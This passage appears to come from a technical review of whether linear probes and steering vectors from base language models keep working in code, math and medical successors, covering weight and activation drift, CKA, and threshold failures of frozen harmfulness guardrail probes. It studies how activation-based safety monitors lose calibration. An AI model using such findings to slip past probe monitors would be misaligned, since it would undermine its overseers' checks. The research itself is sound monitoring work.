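Component $i$ projects the input onto the direction $u_i$, multiplies the result by the singular value $\sigma_i$ and outputs it along the direction $v_i$. The directions $u_i$ and $v_i$ are called singular vectors. For the query matrix of an attention head, the $u_i$ are the directions in the residual stream from which the head computes its queries.

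The OLMo 2 runs started from 1B models that Borodin and colleagues had pretrained on 20, 100 and 400 billion tokens, and from released 1B, 7B and 13B checkpoints trained on 4 or 5 trillion. Each run added 10 to 50 billion tokens at a learning rate of at most $4\times10^{-5}$. This continued pretraining was mild compared with Code Llama's, which had a peak learning rate more than seven times as high and ran at least ten times as long.

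Borodin and colleagues found that singular values hardly changed, while singular vectors changed by an amount that depended on the domain. They measured this change by the absolute cosine between singular vectors before and after training. In both the attention weights and the feedforward layers' gate matrices, the vectors changed least with text, more with a mixture of text and mathematics, and most with pure mathematics. The researchers trained on code only in a preliminary test, so their comparison gives little evidence of where code would fall in this order. In that test, the 1B model's score on HumanEval, a programming benchmark, rose from 4% to 9%.

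A transplant test checked whether the small changes in singular values mattered. Borodin and colleagues took a model trained on mathematics and put back the singular values from before that training, while keeping the new singular vectors:

$$\widetilde W = U_{\text{math}}\,\Sigma_{\text{base}}\,V_{\text{math}}^\top$$

Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, did not change. Singular values do matter in general, since randomly shuffling all of them reduced the model's quality almost to zero. But the model's new mathematical skill evidently came from the rotated singular directions, not from changes in the singular values.

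Singular vectors aren't concept directions, so their turning doesn't show that concept directions have turned too. A singular vector can also turn a long way after a tiny change in the weights. Suppose a matrix has singular values of 1.001 and 1 along its two axes. Adding 0.001 to both off-diagonal entries turns its singular vectors by about 32 degrees, but the matrix's outputs barely change. Borodin and colleagues found the largest turns near peaks in the spectrum, where many singular values lie close together, so some of the turning there may also have little effect on the outputs.

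The changes were also uneven across attention heads. In models pretrained on 4 trillion tokens, some heads changed substantially in every domain, and others changed mainly in one. In the model pretrained on 20 billion tokens, the changes were spread more evenly. Whether a probe survives could therefore depend on which heads supply the concept it reads, and an average over the whole model would not show this. All these results come from one model family and one optimiser, AdamW.

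### Medical fine-tunes beside code and math models

The size of the weight change appears to vary enormously among released models. In *Understanding the Effects of Domain Finetuning on LLMs*, Tanwar, Nathani and colleagues (2025) subtracted base weights from those of specialised models. In the Qwen2.5 family, the medical model Aloe-Beta changed far less than Qwen2.5-Coder-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct. The part of the query matrices' change that lay outside the base model's main directions had a reported magnitude of 0.27 for the medical model, 481 for the code model and 667 for the math model.

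The code and math models had gone through trillion-token continued pretraining and then instruction tuning, while the medical model was a fine-tune, so the comparison is not evidence that training on medicine inherently changes a model less. It does show that results from a fine-tuned medical model are a poor basis for predictions about a heavily trained code or math model.

Tanwar and colleagues also examined which feedforward neurons were active on 100 million tokens of medical papers. In medical versions of Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Phi-3.5, both the pattern of active neurons and the weights stayed close to those of the original models. They conclude that fine-tuning changes only a small part of the representation.

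Their further conclusion that training adds new directions mainly in the feedforward layers is less secure. They measured how much of each weight change fell within the main output directions of the original matrix. For the code model, the share was 0.99 for attention keys but only 0.46 for the feedforward gate. The shapes of the matrices could explain much of this gap. The gate matrix in Qwen2.5-7B turns 3,584 numbers into 18,944, so its original output directions cover at most 19% of the output space. A random change would have a share of at most about $\sqrt{0.19}$, or 0.44. The key matrix has only 512 outputs, and its original directions can cover all of them.

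### Comparing activations in the same coordinates

A saved probe is applied to the adapted model's activations without rotating them first, so a comparison that also leaves the coordinates alone is more relevant. Sparse autoencoders provide one. These small networks learn to rebuild each activation from a few entries in a large dictionary of directions, called features. To detect a feature, the autoencoder takes the activation's dot product with a fixed vector and applies a threshold, much as a probe does.

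*Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?*, a project for a BlueDot Impact course, applied autoencoders from two base models to a Python fine-tune of Gemma-2b and a math fine-tune of Mistral-7B. It found very different results:

| Measurement | Gemma-2b to Python model | Mistral-7B to MetaMath |
|---|---|---|
| Mean cosine of activations | 0.669 | 0.965 |
| Variance explained in base model | 0.97 | 0.68 |
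| Variance explained in fine-tune | −10.27 | 0.58 |
| Mean correlation of feature activity | 0.39 | 0.958 |

The negative figure means that the autoencoder's reconstruction was much worse than guessing the average activation. Even so, about 10% of the sampled features in Gemma correlated above 0.8 with their activity in the base model, so a failed reconstruction doesn't prove that every direction has failed.

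Training on Python is probably not the main reason for the poor Gemma result, because the fine-tune started from the instruction-tuned model, while the autoencoder was trained on the base model. Earlier work had found that Gemma-2b autoencoders fail on the instruction-tuned version, whose weights are unusually far from the base model's. The Mistral result is more encouraging for saved vectors, since most of the sampled features kept nearly the same pattern of activity. But the project tested only one layer of each model, on general text. Both models are also fine-tunes, so neither result shows what happens after continued pretraining on hundreds of billions of tokens.

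A high cosine between activations can also be misleading, because activations from one layer often share a large component that raises the cosine but doesn't help distinguish texts. Suppose every activation consists of a common part of length 5 and an individual part of length 1, at right angles to it. If all the individual parts were replaced with unrelated ones, the cosine between the old and new activations would still be 25/26, or 0.96. A probe separates texts by their individual parts, so it could fail completely.

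### When CKA and direct drift disagree

Wu (2026), in *Representation Drift in Continual Learning*, measured CKA and direct change on the same activations. The direct measure was the total change relative to the original size:

$$r=\frac{\lVert X_{\text{after}}-X_{\text{before}}\rVert_F}{\lVert X_{\text{before}}\rVert_F}$$

Wu trained a 48-layer Qwen model to inflect words in seven languages, one after another, and tested it on math and code problems that were not part of the training. One version kept training a single low-rank adapter. Another trained a new adapter for each language and merged it into the model. A third changed only a memory table indexed by short sequences of tokens. The three versions show how far the measures can diverge, although none is continued pretraining on a domain and each ran with only one random seed.

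| What training changed | Test text | Relative drift | Mean cosine | CKA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory table | Math | 26% | 0.966 | 0.627 |
| Memory table | Code | 15% | 0.989 | 0.986 |
| One shared adapter | Math | 97% | 0.450 | 0.366 |
| One shared adapter | Code | 39% | 0.926 | 0.896 |
| Merged adapters | Math | 64% | 0.789 | 0.127 |
| Merged adapters | Code | 35% | 0.939 | 0.913 |

On math problems, the shared adapter moved the activations further than the merged adapters did, but the merged adapters had the lower CKA. With the memory table, the activations on math kept a cosine of 0.966, while CKA dropped to 0.627. A large common component in the activations could explain this, because CKA subtracts the average and the ordinary cosine doesn't. Wu does not test that explanation.

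Drift can come from a change in length or a change in direction. If an activation's length is multiplied by $\rho$ and its cosine with the old activation is $c$, then

$$\frac{\lVert h'-h\rVert^2}{\lVert h\rVert^2}=(\rho-1)^2+2\rho(1-c)$$

The first term is the change in length, and the second is the change in direction. The change in direction accounted for more than 96% of the squared drift in all six rows, so just rescaling a saved steering vector would not have corrected most of the change.

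The shared adapter moved the math activations by 97%, yet the model became slightly better at predicting the reference solutions. A drift score alone therefore can't distinguish harmful changes from neutral or useful ones.

A preliminary comparison of legal and medical models with their base and instruction-tuned relatives reduced the activations to their two leading principal components and measured how far the centre of each model's activations moved. In most cases the domain-adapted models had shifted more than other members of their family, although the amount varied by model. A shift in average position need not affect a probe's AUC if all the activations move together. Two components also leave out most of the space in which a concept direction could lie.

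### Layers that still fit together

Swapping parts between models gives better evidence of whether their coordinates match than any of these similarity scores. A layer from the base model was trained on inputs in that model's coordinates, so if it still works inside the adapted model, those coordinates must mean largely the same thing in both.

*Disentangling Continued Pre-Training* (Tran, Tran et al., 2026) reports that swapping 50% of the parameters between base models and versions adapted to new languages reduced performance by only 0.3%. The paper concludes that continued pretraining preserves a "semantic hub" of layers that solve tasks, while "interface layers" adjust to the new mix of tokens. If the same is true of code and math training, a probe for meaning should be more likely to keep working in the hub than near the model's input or output. But code and math training might change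 the hub more because it also brings new content, whereas a new language can express familiar content in new words.

Borodin and colleagues ran a similar test on models trained on mathematics, restoring attention heads to their state before that training. In the 7B model they could restore up to 60% of heads without a significant loss of quality, and restoring about 15% raised math accuracy by up to 4%. In the released 32B model they restored every head, not just the ones that mattered least, and accuracy on GSM8K still improved. The old heads must therefore have been able to use the output of the newly trained feedforward layers.

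In language adaptation, by contrast, Tran and colleagues found that attention changed more than the feedforward layers, and that replacing the adapted attention weights substantially reduced performance. Attention seems to account for more of the adaptation when the language changes than when the subject does, though the studies also used different models and methods.

Borodin and colleagues also averaged the weights of models they had trained on different domains. With long pretraining, the averaged models performed about as well as linear interpolation between the two originals' performance would predict, or better. If each domain had rotated the residual stream in its own way, averaging would probably have produced a model far worse than either original.

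Some evidence suggests that later layers change more. In OLMo 2, the feedforward weights changed most in the later layers in every domain. Wu found that the shared adapter moved math activations by 57% at layer 24 and 139% at layer 36. In the medical Llama model, the pattern of active neurons stayed close to the base model's until the final layers, but the medical Qwen model showed no such trend. A middle-layer probe is therefore a reasonable first choice, but its layer still needs testing in each adapted model.

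### What each measure implies for one concept direction

When a researcher applies an old probe $w$ to an adapted model, the score for a text $x$ changes by

$$w\cdot\big(h_{\text{adapted}}(x)-h_{\text{base}}(x)\big)$$

If this number differs between texts, their ranking can change, but if it is the same for all texts, only the threshold is affected. Anyone who can run both models can calculate it. The broader measures combine thousands of directions, so each can be misleadingly large or small.

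| Measurement | Why it can look good when the old probe fails | Why it can look bad when the old probe works |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | The activations have rotated, or the concept accounts for little variance | Texts now differ in other ways that the probe doesn't read |
| Cosine or relative drift of activations | A large common component hides changes in the individual parts | The change is perpendicular to the probe or the same for every text |
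| Distance between weights | A small update happens to affect the concept | A large update affects other directions, or the flattened weights are out of line |
| Agreement of singular vectors | The change comes from a different matrix | Components of nearly equal strength have mixed |
| Sparse autoencoder transfer | Most features transfer, but not those related to the concept | Other directions have changed enough to spoil the reconstruction |
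| Swapping layers or heads | The coordinates mostly match, but this concept has moved | The swapped part has lost a skill unrelated to the concept |

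## Why a fixed probe can survive a rotated direction

A linear probe's score is $w\cdot h+b$, so moving the activation $h$ by $\delta$ changes the score by $w\cdot\delta$. Movement perpendicular to $w$ doesn't change the score. A residual stream with 4,096 coordinates has 4,095 independent directions perpendicular to $w$. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, call the space these directions span the "probe-invisible subspace".

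A large drift can therefore do little harm. If $\delta$ pointed in a random direction in 4096 dimensions, its component along $w$ would typically be about $1/\sqrt{4096}=1/64$ of its length. But training doesn't move activations at random, and some changes may lie mainly along the directions that carry a concept. We can tell from the geometry which changes matter and how much, but not which ones a given training run will produce.

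### A common shift breaks the threshold and spares the ranking

As in the film-review example, adding the same vector to every activation leaves the AUC unchanged, but the old threshold can fail badly. If the scores of harmless texts follow a bell curve, a threshold that flags 1% of them lies 2.33 standard deviations above their mean. If all scores then rise by 1.3 standard deviations, the same threshold flags about 15% of the harmless texts.

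Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, found a case with almost these numbers. They trained a probe for harmful prompts on the base version of Mistral 7B, set its threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, and applied both to the instruction-tuned version. The false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, while the AUC fell only from 0.917 to 0.911. The share of harmful prompts caught also rose, from 40% to 79%, because their scores had risen too.

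The false positive rate can also fall. Between versions 0.1 and 0.2 of Mistral 7B Instruct, it dropped to about a twentieth of its earlier value and detection fell from 74% to 37%, while the AUC stayed above 0.97. The update raised the rotary base from 10,000 to 1,000,000, as Code Llama's developers did, but it also changed the weights, so the rotary base may not be the cause.

Shire and Kim made 18 such comparisons. The false-positive rate at least doubled in ten and fell by more than half in one, but the AUC never changed by more than 0.006. None of the successors was a code, math or biomedical model. The comparison closest to continued pretraining was between Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, both general base models. False positives roughly tripled between them, while the AUC stayed at 0.916.

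A pure shift doesn't explain everything, because the spread of the scores can change as well. Shire and Kim modelled both effects by mapping each old score $s$ on a harmless prompt to

$$\tilde s=\mu_1+(s-\mu_0)\,\frac{\sigma_1}{\sigma_0}$$

where $\mu_0$ and $\sigma_0$ are the mean and standard deviation of these scores before the update, and $\mu_1$ and $\sigma_1$ are the same quantities after it. In one set of 63 tests, the mapped scores gave the change in the false-positive rate to within a factor of 1.5 in 57 cases. Among the 22 cases where the rate had really moved, they did so in 17.

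Harmful and harmless texts may also shift by different amounts, in which case a correction based only on harmless texts can't be fully reliable. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) tested such a correction on models that had been compromised by fine-tuning on a few samples, keeping the old probe and using harmless prompts to reset only its threshold. Accuracy improved in many cases but stayed below what the best threshold would have given, and in some cases it got worse.

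### A change of scale alters confidence and steering strength

If training makes every activation $\rho$ times as long, $w\cdot h$ grows by the same factor and $b$ stays fixed, so the ranking again stays the same. However, the probabilities from a logistic probe change. With $b=0$, a score of 2 means a probability of 0.88, and doubling the activation raises the probability to 0.98 although the text is the same. A fixed threshold can also fail. In the film-review example, shrinking every activation to 0.4 of its length would lower the positive reviews' scores from 16 to 6.4, so all four reviews would fall below the threshold of 8.

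Steering has a similar problem. Adding a vector of length 10 is a 10% change to an activation of length 100 and a 5% change to one of length 200. According to *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation* (2025), a Llama 8B model required much smaller steering coefficients than a Qwen 7B model, whose activations were generally longer. These models are unrelated, but long training could create a milder mismatch between a base model and its successor.

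One remedy is to set the steering strength relative to activation length, as Moskvoretskii and colleagues did. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) does this separately for each activation as it is steered. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) instead scales a truth direction so that adding it raises the average false statement's probe score to that of the average true statement. The two methods give different strengths if training lengthens the activations without moving the classes further apart. The second is closer to what steering is meant to do, but it needs labelled texts.

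### How much separation a rotation costs

Now suppose the concept direction itself has turned. In the adapted model, let each class form a round Gaussian cloud with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every direction, and let $\Delta$ be the vector from the negative mean to the positive mean. The class separation, measured in standard deviations, is

$$d'=\frac{\lVert\Delta\rVert}{\sigma}$$

The adapted model's own difference-of-means probe points along $\Delta$. The transferred probe points along the base model's direction, a unit vector $u$ at an angle $\theta$ to $\Delta$. Projecting the clouds onto $u$ reduces the distance between their means to $u\cdot\Delta=\lVert\Delta\rVert\cos\theta$. The spread is still $\sigma$, because a round cloud is equally wide in every direction. The transferred probe therefore keeps a share $\cos\theta$ of the separation:

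$$d'_{\text{transferred}}=\frac{\lVert\Delta\rVert\cos\theta}{\sigma}=d'\cos\theta$$

To convert a separation to an AUC, take one random positive score and subtract one random negative score. The difference has mean $d'\sigma$ and standard deviation $\sqrt2\,\sigma$, since the variances of the two scores add. The AUC is the probability that this difference is above zero:

$$\text{AUC}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{d'}{\sqrt2}\right),\qquad d'=\sqrt2\;\Phi^{-1}(\text{AUC})$$

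Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Tsatsos uses this derivation as a reference point for measured losses.

If the adapted model's own probe has an AUC of 0.90, then $\Phi^{-1}(0.90)=1.28$ and $d'$ is about 1.81. A transferred probe at an angle of 35° keeps $\cos 35° = 0.82$ of that separation, or about 1.48, so its AUC is $\Phi(1.05)$, or about 0.85. The table gives the same calculation for other cases.

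| Angle | Share of separation kept | AUC if own probe has 0.80 | AUC if own probe has 0.90 | AUC if own probe has 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20° | 0.94 | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| 35° | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| 60° | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.88 |
| 80° | 0.17 | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.66 |

Small rotations barely reduce the probe's separation between the classes because the cosine is nearly flat around zero. A 10° rotation reduces it by 1.5%. At 90° the AUC falls to 0.5, and beyond that the probe ranks the classes in the wrong order.

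This calculation starts from the AUC of the adapted model's own probe, which may differ from the base model's. Suppose the base model's probe has an AUC of 0.90, and further training makes the concept easier to separate, so the adapted model's own probe reaches 0.94. If the direction also rotates by 35°, the base model's probe would still score about 0.90 on the adapted model. Someone who compared only that probe's scores before and after training would conclude that nothing had changed.

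### When the classes are not round

Real activations vary far more in some directions than in others, and then the angle alone doesn't determine the loss. Let $\Sigma$ be the covariance matrix of the activations within each class in the adapted model, the same for both classes. The separation along any probe $w$ is

$$d'(w)=\frac{w\cdot\Delta}{\sqrt{w^\top\Sigma\,w}}$$

The best possible linear probe is $\Sigma^{-1}\Delta$, which puts less weight on noisy directions. Its separation is $\sqrt{\Delta^\top\Sigma^{-1}\Delta}$, so the transferred probe keeps the share

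$$\frac{w\cdot\Delta}{\sqrt{(\Delta^\top\Sigma^{-1}\Delta)\,(w^\top\Sigma\,w)}}$$

Radar engineers use the square of this ratio to measure how much a fixed filter loses in detecting a known signal against noise, as *A short overview of adaptive multichannel filters SNR loss analysis* (2021) explains.

Take two dimensions. In the adapted model the concept lies along the first axis, with a standard deviation of 1 there and a separation of 1.81. The old probe is at 35° to that axis, so $w=(0.82,\,0.57)$. If the standard deviation along the second axis is $\sigma_2$, the share kept is

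$$\frac{\cos 35^\circ}{\sqrt{\cos^2 35^\circ+\sigma_2^2\,\sin^2 35^\circ}}$$

| Standard deviation along second axis | Share of separation kept | AUC of transferred probe |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| 1 (round clouds) | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 0.14 | 0.57 |

The angle is 35° in every row. The old probe loses almost no separation if it now tilts toward a direction in which texts barely differ, because it picks up almost no noise there, but it is close to useless if texts differ a lot in that direction for unrelated reasons. Tsatsos found that probes moved to distilled reasoning models kept somewhat more separation than $\cos\theta$, which suggests that part of the rotation was toward directions in which texts barely differ.

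An old probe can even beat a new one. Suppose the class means in the adapted model differ by $\Delta=(2,2)$, and both classes have standard deviations of 1 and 3 along the two axes. A new difference-of-means probe points along $(1,1)$ and has an AUC of 0.81, because half its weight is on the noisy axis. An old probe along $(1,0)$ is 45° away and has an AUC of 0.92. The best linear probe reaches 0.93. A difference-of-means probe is therefore an unreliable guide to the best linear probe's AUC when the classes are spread much more widely in some directions than in others. *The Geometry of Truth* includes a proof that, for Gaussian classes with equal covariance $\Sigma$ and unlimited data, logistic regression finds the direction $\Sigma^{-1}\Delta$, so it is a better choice for the adapted model's own probe.

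The cosine rule still holds after whitening, which multiplies every activation by $\Sigma^{-1/2}$ and makes both clouds round. The share kept is then exactly the cosine of the angle between the old probe and the new concept direction in the whitened space.

### Why raw cosines mislead

The angles researchers report come from cosines, which a few extreme coordinates can dominate. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, found that a handful of activations can be up to 100,000 times larger than others. In Llama 2 7B, they occur in two fixed coordinates, 1415 and 2533, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. The model depends on these values, but they contain little information about the text. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) notes that setting them to zero severely damages performance, but replacing them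 with their averages does no significant harm.

A difference of means cancels any value that is the same for every text. But if the averaged tokens include the first full stop slightly more often in one class than in the other, a large value unrelated to the concept can remain in that coordinate.

Suppose the base model's direction is $(1,0,10)$ and the adapted model's is $(0,1,10)$. The concept has moved entirely from the first coordinate to the second. The third coordinate has a standard deviation of 100, so the 10 in each direction is noise. The raw cosine is $100/101$, or 0.99, which looks like almost perfect agreement. If the adapted model's noise had been $-10$, the cosine would have been $-0.99$.

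Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation in the base model, here 1, 1 and 100, gives $(1,0,0.1)$ and $(0,1,0.1)$. Their cosine is 0.01, which correctly shows that the concept has moved. *All Bark and No Bite* (Timkey and van Schijndel, 2021) used standardisation for this purpose on older models such as BERT and GPT-2. In those models, one to five coordinates dominated the cosines between words.

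Tsatsos shows how unstable raw cosines can be for concept directions. Between Qwen2.5-Math-7B and a distilled successor, the raw cosine for the harmfulness direction ranged from 0.63 to 0.99, depending on the groups of prompts used. After division by the base model's standard deviations, it averaged 0.82 with a margin of only 0.007. Both models' activations have to be divided by the same numbers, since otherwise the two directions are in different units. If a probe was trained on standardised activations, each of its weights also needs to be divided by its coordinate's standard deviation before being compared with weights on raw activations.

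Standardising has limits. A coordinate that barely varies in the base model gets divided by a tiny number, so a small change in it after training can look enormous. It also ignores correlations between coordinates. Whitening accounts for them, and *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026) gives a whitened cosine for two directions $r$ and $s$:

$$\cos_w(r,s)=\frac{r^\top\Sigma^{-1}s}{\sqrt{(r^\top\Sigma^{-1}r)\,(s^\top\Sigma^{-1}s)}}$$

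The difficulty is estimating $\Sigma$. That paper uses 600 prompts, which can reveal variation in at most 599 directions, but a residual stream can have thousands of dimensions. In the remaining directions, the estimated variance comes only from the small constant that the method adds to the diagonal of $\Sigma$, so the answer may depend heavily on that constant.

No set of coordinates for a layer's activations is uniquely correct. *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (Cain, 2026) applied an invertible linear map to one layer of a small digit classifier and undid it in the next layer's weights. The predictions were identical, but cosines between activations changed by 0.13 on average. A transferred probe's AUC does not depend on the choice of coordinates, because rewriting both the probe and the activations in new coordinates gives the same scores. When the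 cosine and the AUC lead to different conclusions about whether a probe still works, the AUC is more reliable.

### What the same angle does to steering

A steering vector of length 1 that is 35° from the adapted model's concept direction has a component of 0.82 along that direction and 0.57 perpendicular to it. Multiplying the vector by 1.22 restores the component along the concept direction to 1, but also increases the perpendicular component to 0.70. At 70°, the vector would have to be almost three times as long, and the perpendicular component would be 2.7 times as large as the one along the concept direction. These figures apply to angles measured in the raw coordinates where the vector is added. An angle measured after standardising can correspond to a different split.

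Movement perpendicular to $w$ doesn't change a probe's score, but the perpendicular part of a steering vector may still affect the later layers of the model. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that much of this part is harmless because many directions have almost no effect on the output. They steered Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 3B chat models toward traits such as formality and truthfulness, then added random perpendicular vectors. This made little difference to classifiers' ratings of the traits. However, the added vectors had length 1, which may have been small compared with the steering vector.

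The other test used a perpendicular vector as long as the steering vector, which is equivalent to a 45° rotation with some extra length. Adding it changed the next-token scores by 85% to 105% as much as steering had in the Qwen model, and by 54% to 84% as much in the Llama model. Trait ratings and token scores measure different things, and a perpendicular vector can evidently leave one trait unchanged while altering much else in the output.

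The perpendicular part of an old steering vector may disturb other behaviours, depending on where it points. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) steered three open models toward about 50 behaviours each and had another model rate the effect on 67 behaviours. Random directions changed the ratings by only about 0.007 on a four-point scale. Directions for real behaviours had significant side effects on a third to a half of the other behaviours tested, typically of 0.20 to 0.25 points. The perpendicular part could resemble either kind of direction.

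A steering direction's cosine with known directions is not enough to predict its side effects. In the same experiments, similarity between steering directions explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects, and a direction's cosine with the refusal direction did not predict how much steering with it changed refusal.

How a direction was extracted also matters. *The Geometry of Truth* compared directions as probes and as steering vectors in LLaMA-2-13B, without any further training. Logistic regression and the difference of means classified statements about Spanish words with similar accuracy. With one training set, adding the difference-of-means vector to false statements moved the model's answers 77% of the way toward those for true statements, while adding the logistic regression vector moved them 13%. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the figures were closer, at 58% and 55%. Logistic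 regression tilts its vector to cancel noise, which helps classification, but adding the tilted vector doesn't reproduce the difference between a false statement and a true one. An extraction method that produces a better transferred probe may therefore produce a worse transferred steering vector.

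## Truth, sentiment and harmfulness probes on adapted models

The arXiv searches found no study that applied a base model's probe, unchanged, to a code, math or biomedical model. The nearest evidence comes from chat models, distilled reasoning models and a version of Llama 2 trained further on Chinese text. The most careful test is for harmfulness, and there are several for truth. For sentiment, the searches found no test of an unchanged probe, even on a chat model.

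### Truth probes on descendants of Llama 2

Zhang and colleagues built their truth classifiers from TruthfulQA, pairing each question with a true answer for the positive examples and a false answer for the negative ones. They trained on four fifths of the data and tested on the rest. They tried a linear classifier and three kinds of neural network, but only the linear classifier is a probe in the sense used here. At layer 18 it reached 74% to 76% on the descendants, somewhat below their summary figure of about 80%.

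The table gives the percentage accuracy of the linear classifier trained on one layer of Llama-2-7B and applied to the same layer of each model.

| Layer | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-chat | Vicuna 1.5 | Xwin-LM | Chinese-LLaMA-2 | Four unrelated models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 80.0 | 74.4 | 76.4 | 74.2 | 75.8 | 45.1 to 50.9 |
| 24 | 77.2 | 72.3 | 73.9 | 75.5 | 70.6 | 47.8 to 52.4 |
| 30 | 74.5 | 70.6 | 73.6 | 73.0 | 70.5 | 49.5 to 52.7 |

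Zhang and colleagues included Code Llama and Llemma in the CKA comparison, where both models scored above 0.99, but reported no matching probe results for them.

Chinese-LLaMA-2 comes closest to continued pretraining, with nearly three times as many added tokens as BioMistral. The probe lost 4 to 7 percentage points on it, depending on the layer, and 1 to 6 points on the three chat models. This is mildly encouraging for the shorter biomedical runs, but it is little evidence about Code Llama, which received almost 40 times as many tokens as Chinese-LLaMA-2.

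Zhang and colleagues don't report how well a new linear classifier would perform on each descendant. The drop in performance could therefore come from a rotated direction, a shift shared by all the scores, or truth becoming harder to decode.

It is also unclear what the classifier detects. *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (2024) describes a similar probe, trained on TruthfulQA, whose accuracy was close to chance on some of the eight other datasets used to test it. A TruthfulQA probe may depend partly on how that dataset's true and false answers differ in wording or subject. If so, its survival in Vicuna shows that this narrower feature survived.

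### Truth probes after instruction tuning

Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, make the missing comparison with the successor's own probe, but only for instruction-tuned models. They used six sets of simple statements on subjects such as city locations, Spanish word meanings and chemical symbols. For each test, they computed a difference of means from five sets and used it to classify the sixth.

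The probe trained on Llama 3.1 8B was first tested on two successors, Meta's Instruct model and a supervised fine-tune called Tulu 3. In these 12 comparisons, the transferred probe's accuracy was between 2.3 points below and 3.8 points above that of the successor's own probe. From Mistral 7B to its Instruct version, the range over six comparisons was 0.2 points below to 4.7 above. The comparison with the successor's own probe is needed because accuracy can also change with the model. On the city statements, the Llama base probe scored 81% on the base model and 96% on the Instruct model, but the Instruct model's own probe scored 95%, so the gain came from the model and not from the probe.

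The transferred probe did better than the adapted model's own probe in 12 of the 18 comparisons. This is possible because each model's own probe was only a difference of means and was tested on a kind of statement absent from its training data.

Du and colleagues left out a supervised fine-tune of Mistral because it performed no better than guessing on these datasets. The published results therefore cover only adapted models that could still do the task.

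For simple facts, a truth direction seems to survive instruction tuning with little or no loss, but other kinds of falsehood may behave differently. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that, in Llama 3.3 70B, probes for any of five types of truth worked well on the other four, while a probe trained on sycophantic lying failed on these types. Probes generalised much better between sycophancy and the other types in base models, so post-training had evidently moved sycophancy toward a separate direction.

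A base model's truth probe could therefore stay accurate on statements about cities but lose accuracy on sycophantic answers. There is no obvious reason why continued pretraining on code would separate those two concepts, but it might separate others, such as the correctness of a program and the truth of a sentence.

### Limits that exist before any further training

Some truth probes fail on certain statements even in the model they came from. Two common difficulties are the type of truth, which is the subject of *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, and negation. According to *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), probes on Llama 2 7B did not generalise to negated statements on any of the six topics tested. Probes on Llama 3.1 8B did so on four topics, and those on Llama 3.1 70B Instruct on all six.

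If a truth probe trained on Llama 2 7B misjudges sentences containing "not" in a model descended from it, such as Llemma, the additional training on code and mathematics may not be the cause.

In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) tested truth probes at every layer, mainly in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. From layer 4 onward, a probe trained on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" separated true from false almost perfectly on new statements of that kind. Between layers 4 and 10, however, its AUC on the negated versions was close to 0, meaning it ranked nearly all the false ones above the true ones. This problem disappeared in the middle layers.

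Arithmetic is the more serious problem for monitoring a math model. The correctness of an equation became detectable much later in the network than the truth of a factual statement. At layer 12, roughly the depth that Du and colleagues chose for their truth direction, a probe trained on one-operation equations had an AUC of only about 0.65 on other one-operation equations. Probes from later layers did well on these but much worse on equations with two or three operations. A probe trained on two-operation equations still stayed below 0.65 on three-operation equations.

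Counting gave a similar result. A probe trained on claims about how many of two cities lie in a given country had an AUC of 0.57 on claims about lists of five cities. A probe trained on the longer lists reached 0.82, so the activations contained the information, but in a different direction.

A truth probe from a general model is therefore a poor candidate for checking calculations in Llemma or Qwen2.5-Math, regardless of how continued pretraining affects its direction. Math training could also change the layer at which a probe can first detect correctness. A transfer test that compares only matching layers would then record a failure even if the old direction still worked a few layers earlier or later. None of these studies tests for such a shift between layers.

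Prompt wording can also change truth directions. When Poulis and colleagues put the question "Is the following correct?" before each statement, the truth directions for simple facts in the early and middle layers were almost perpendicular to those found without the question. A researcher who gives the base model plain sentences and the adapted model a question-and-answer template could easily mistake this effect for drift.

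### Harmfulness probes and Qwen2.5-Math

In October 2026, Tsatsos published the most thorough test of an unchanged harmfulness probe. The study uses Qwen2.5-Math-7B as a starting model, so it tests transfer *out of* a math-adapted model. Testing transfer *into* one would require training the probe on the general Qwen2.5-7B and applying it to Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

The other three starting models, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-32B, are general base models. Each of the four has an instruction-tuned version and a distilled version that DeepSeek fine-tuned on reasoning generated by its stronger model, R1.

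The prompts came from XSTest, a set of 250 safe and 200 unsafe requests that share alarming words. For example, a question about how to kill a Python process has a counterpart about killing a person. Tsatsos averaged activations over the last eight tokens of each prompt and fitted a logistic regression. To keep the probe from succeeding by memorising a type of question, he divided the prompts into eight groups by type, trained on seven and tested on the eighth. He also chose the layer using only the training groups.

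| Starting model (AUC of its probe) | Successor | Transferred probe's AUC | Own probe's AUC | Rotation | Share of separation kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B (0.878) | Distilled | 0.875 | 0.881 | 34.9° | 0.98 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B (0.878) | Instruction-tuned | 0.872 | 0.899 | 33.6° | 0.91 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (0.908) | Distilled | 0.897 | 0.930 | 35.1° | 0.88 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (0.908) | Instruction-tuned | 0.925 | 0.948 | 24.2° | 0.90 |
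| Qwen2.5-14B (0.899) | Distilled | 0.903 | 0.923 | 31.2° | 0.92 |
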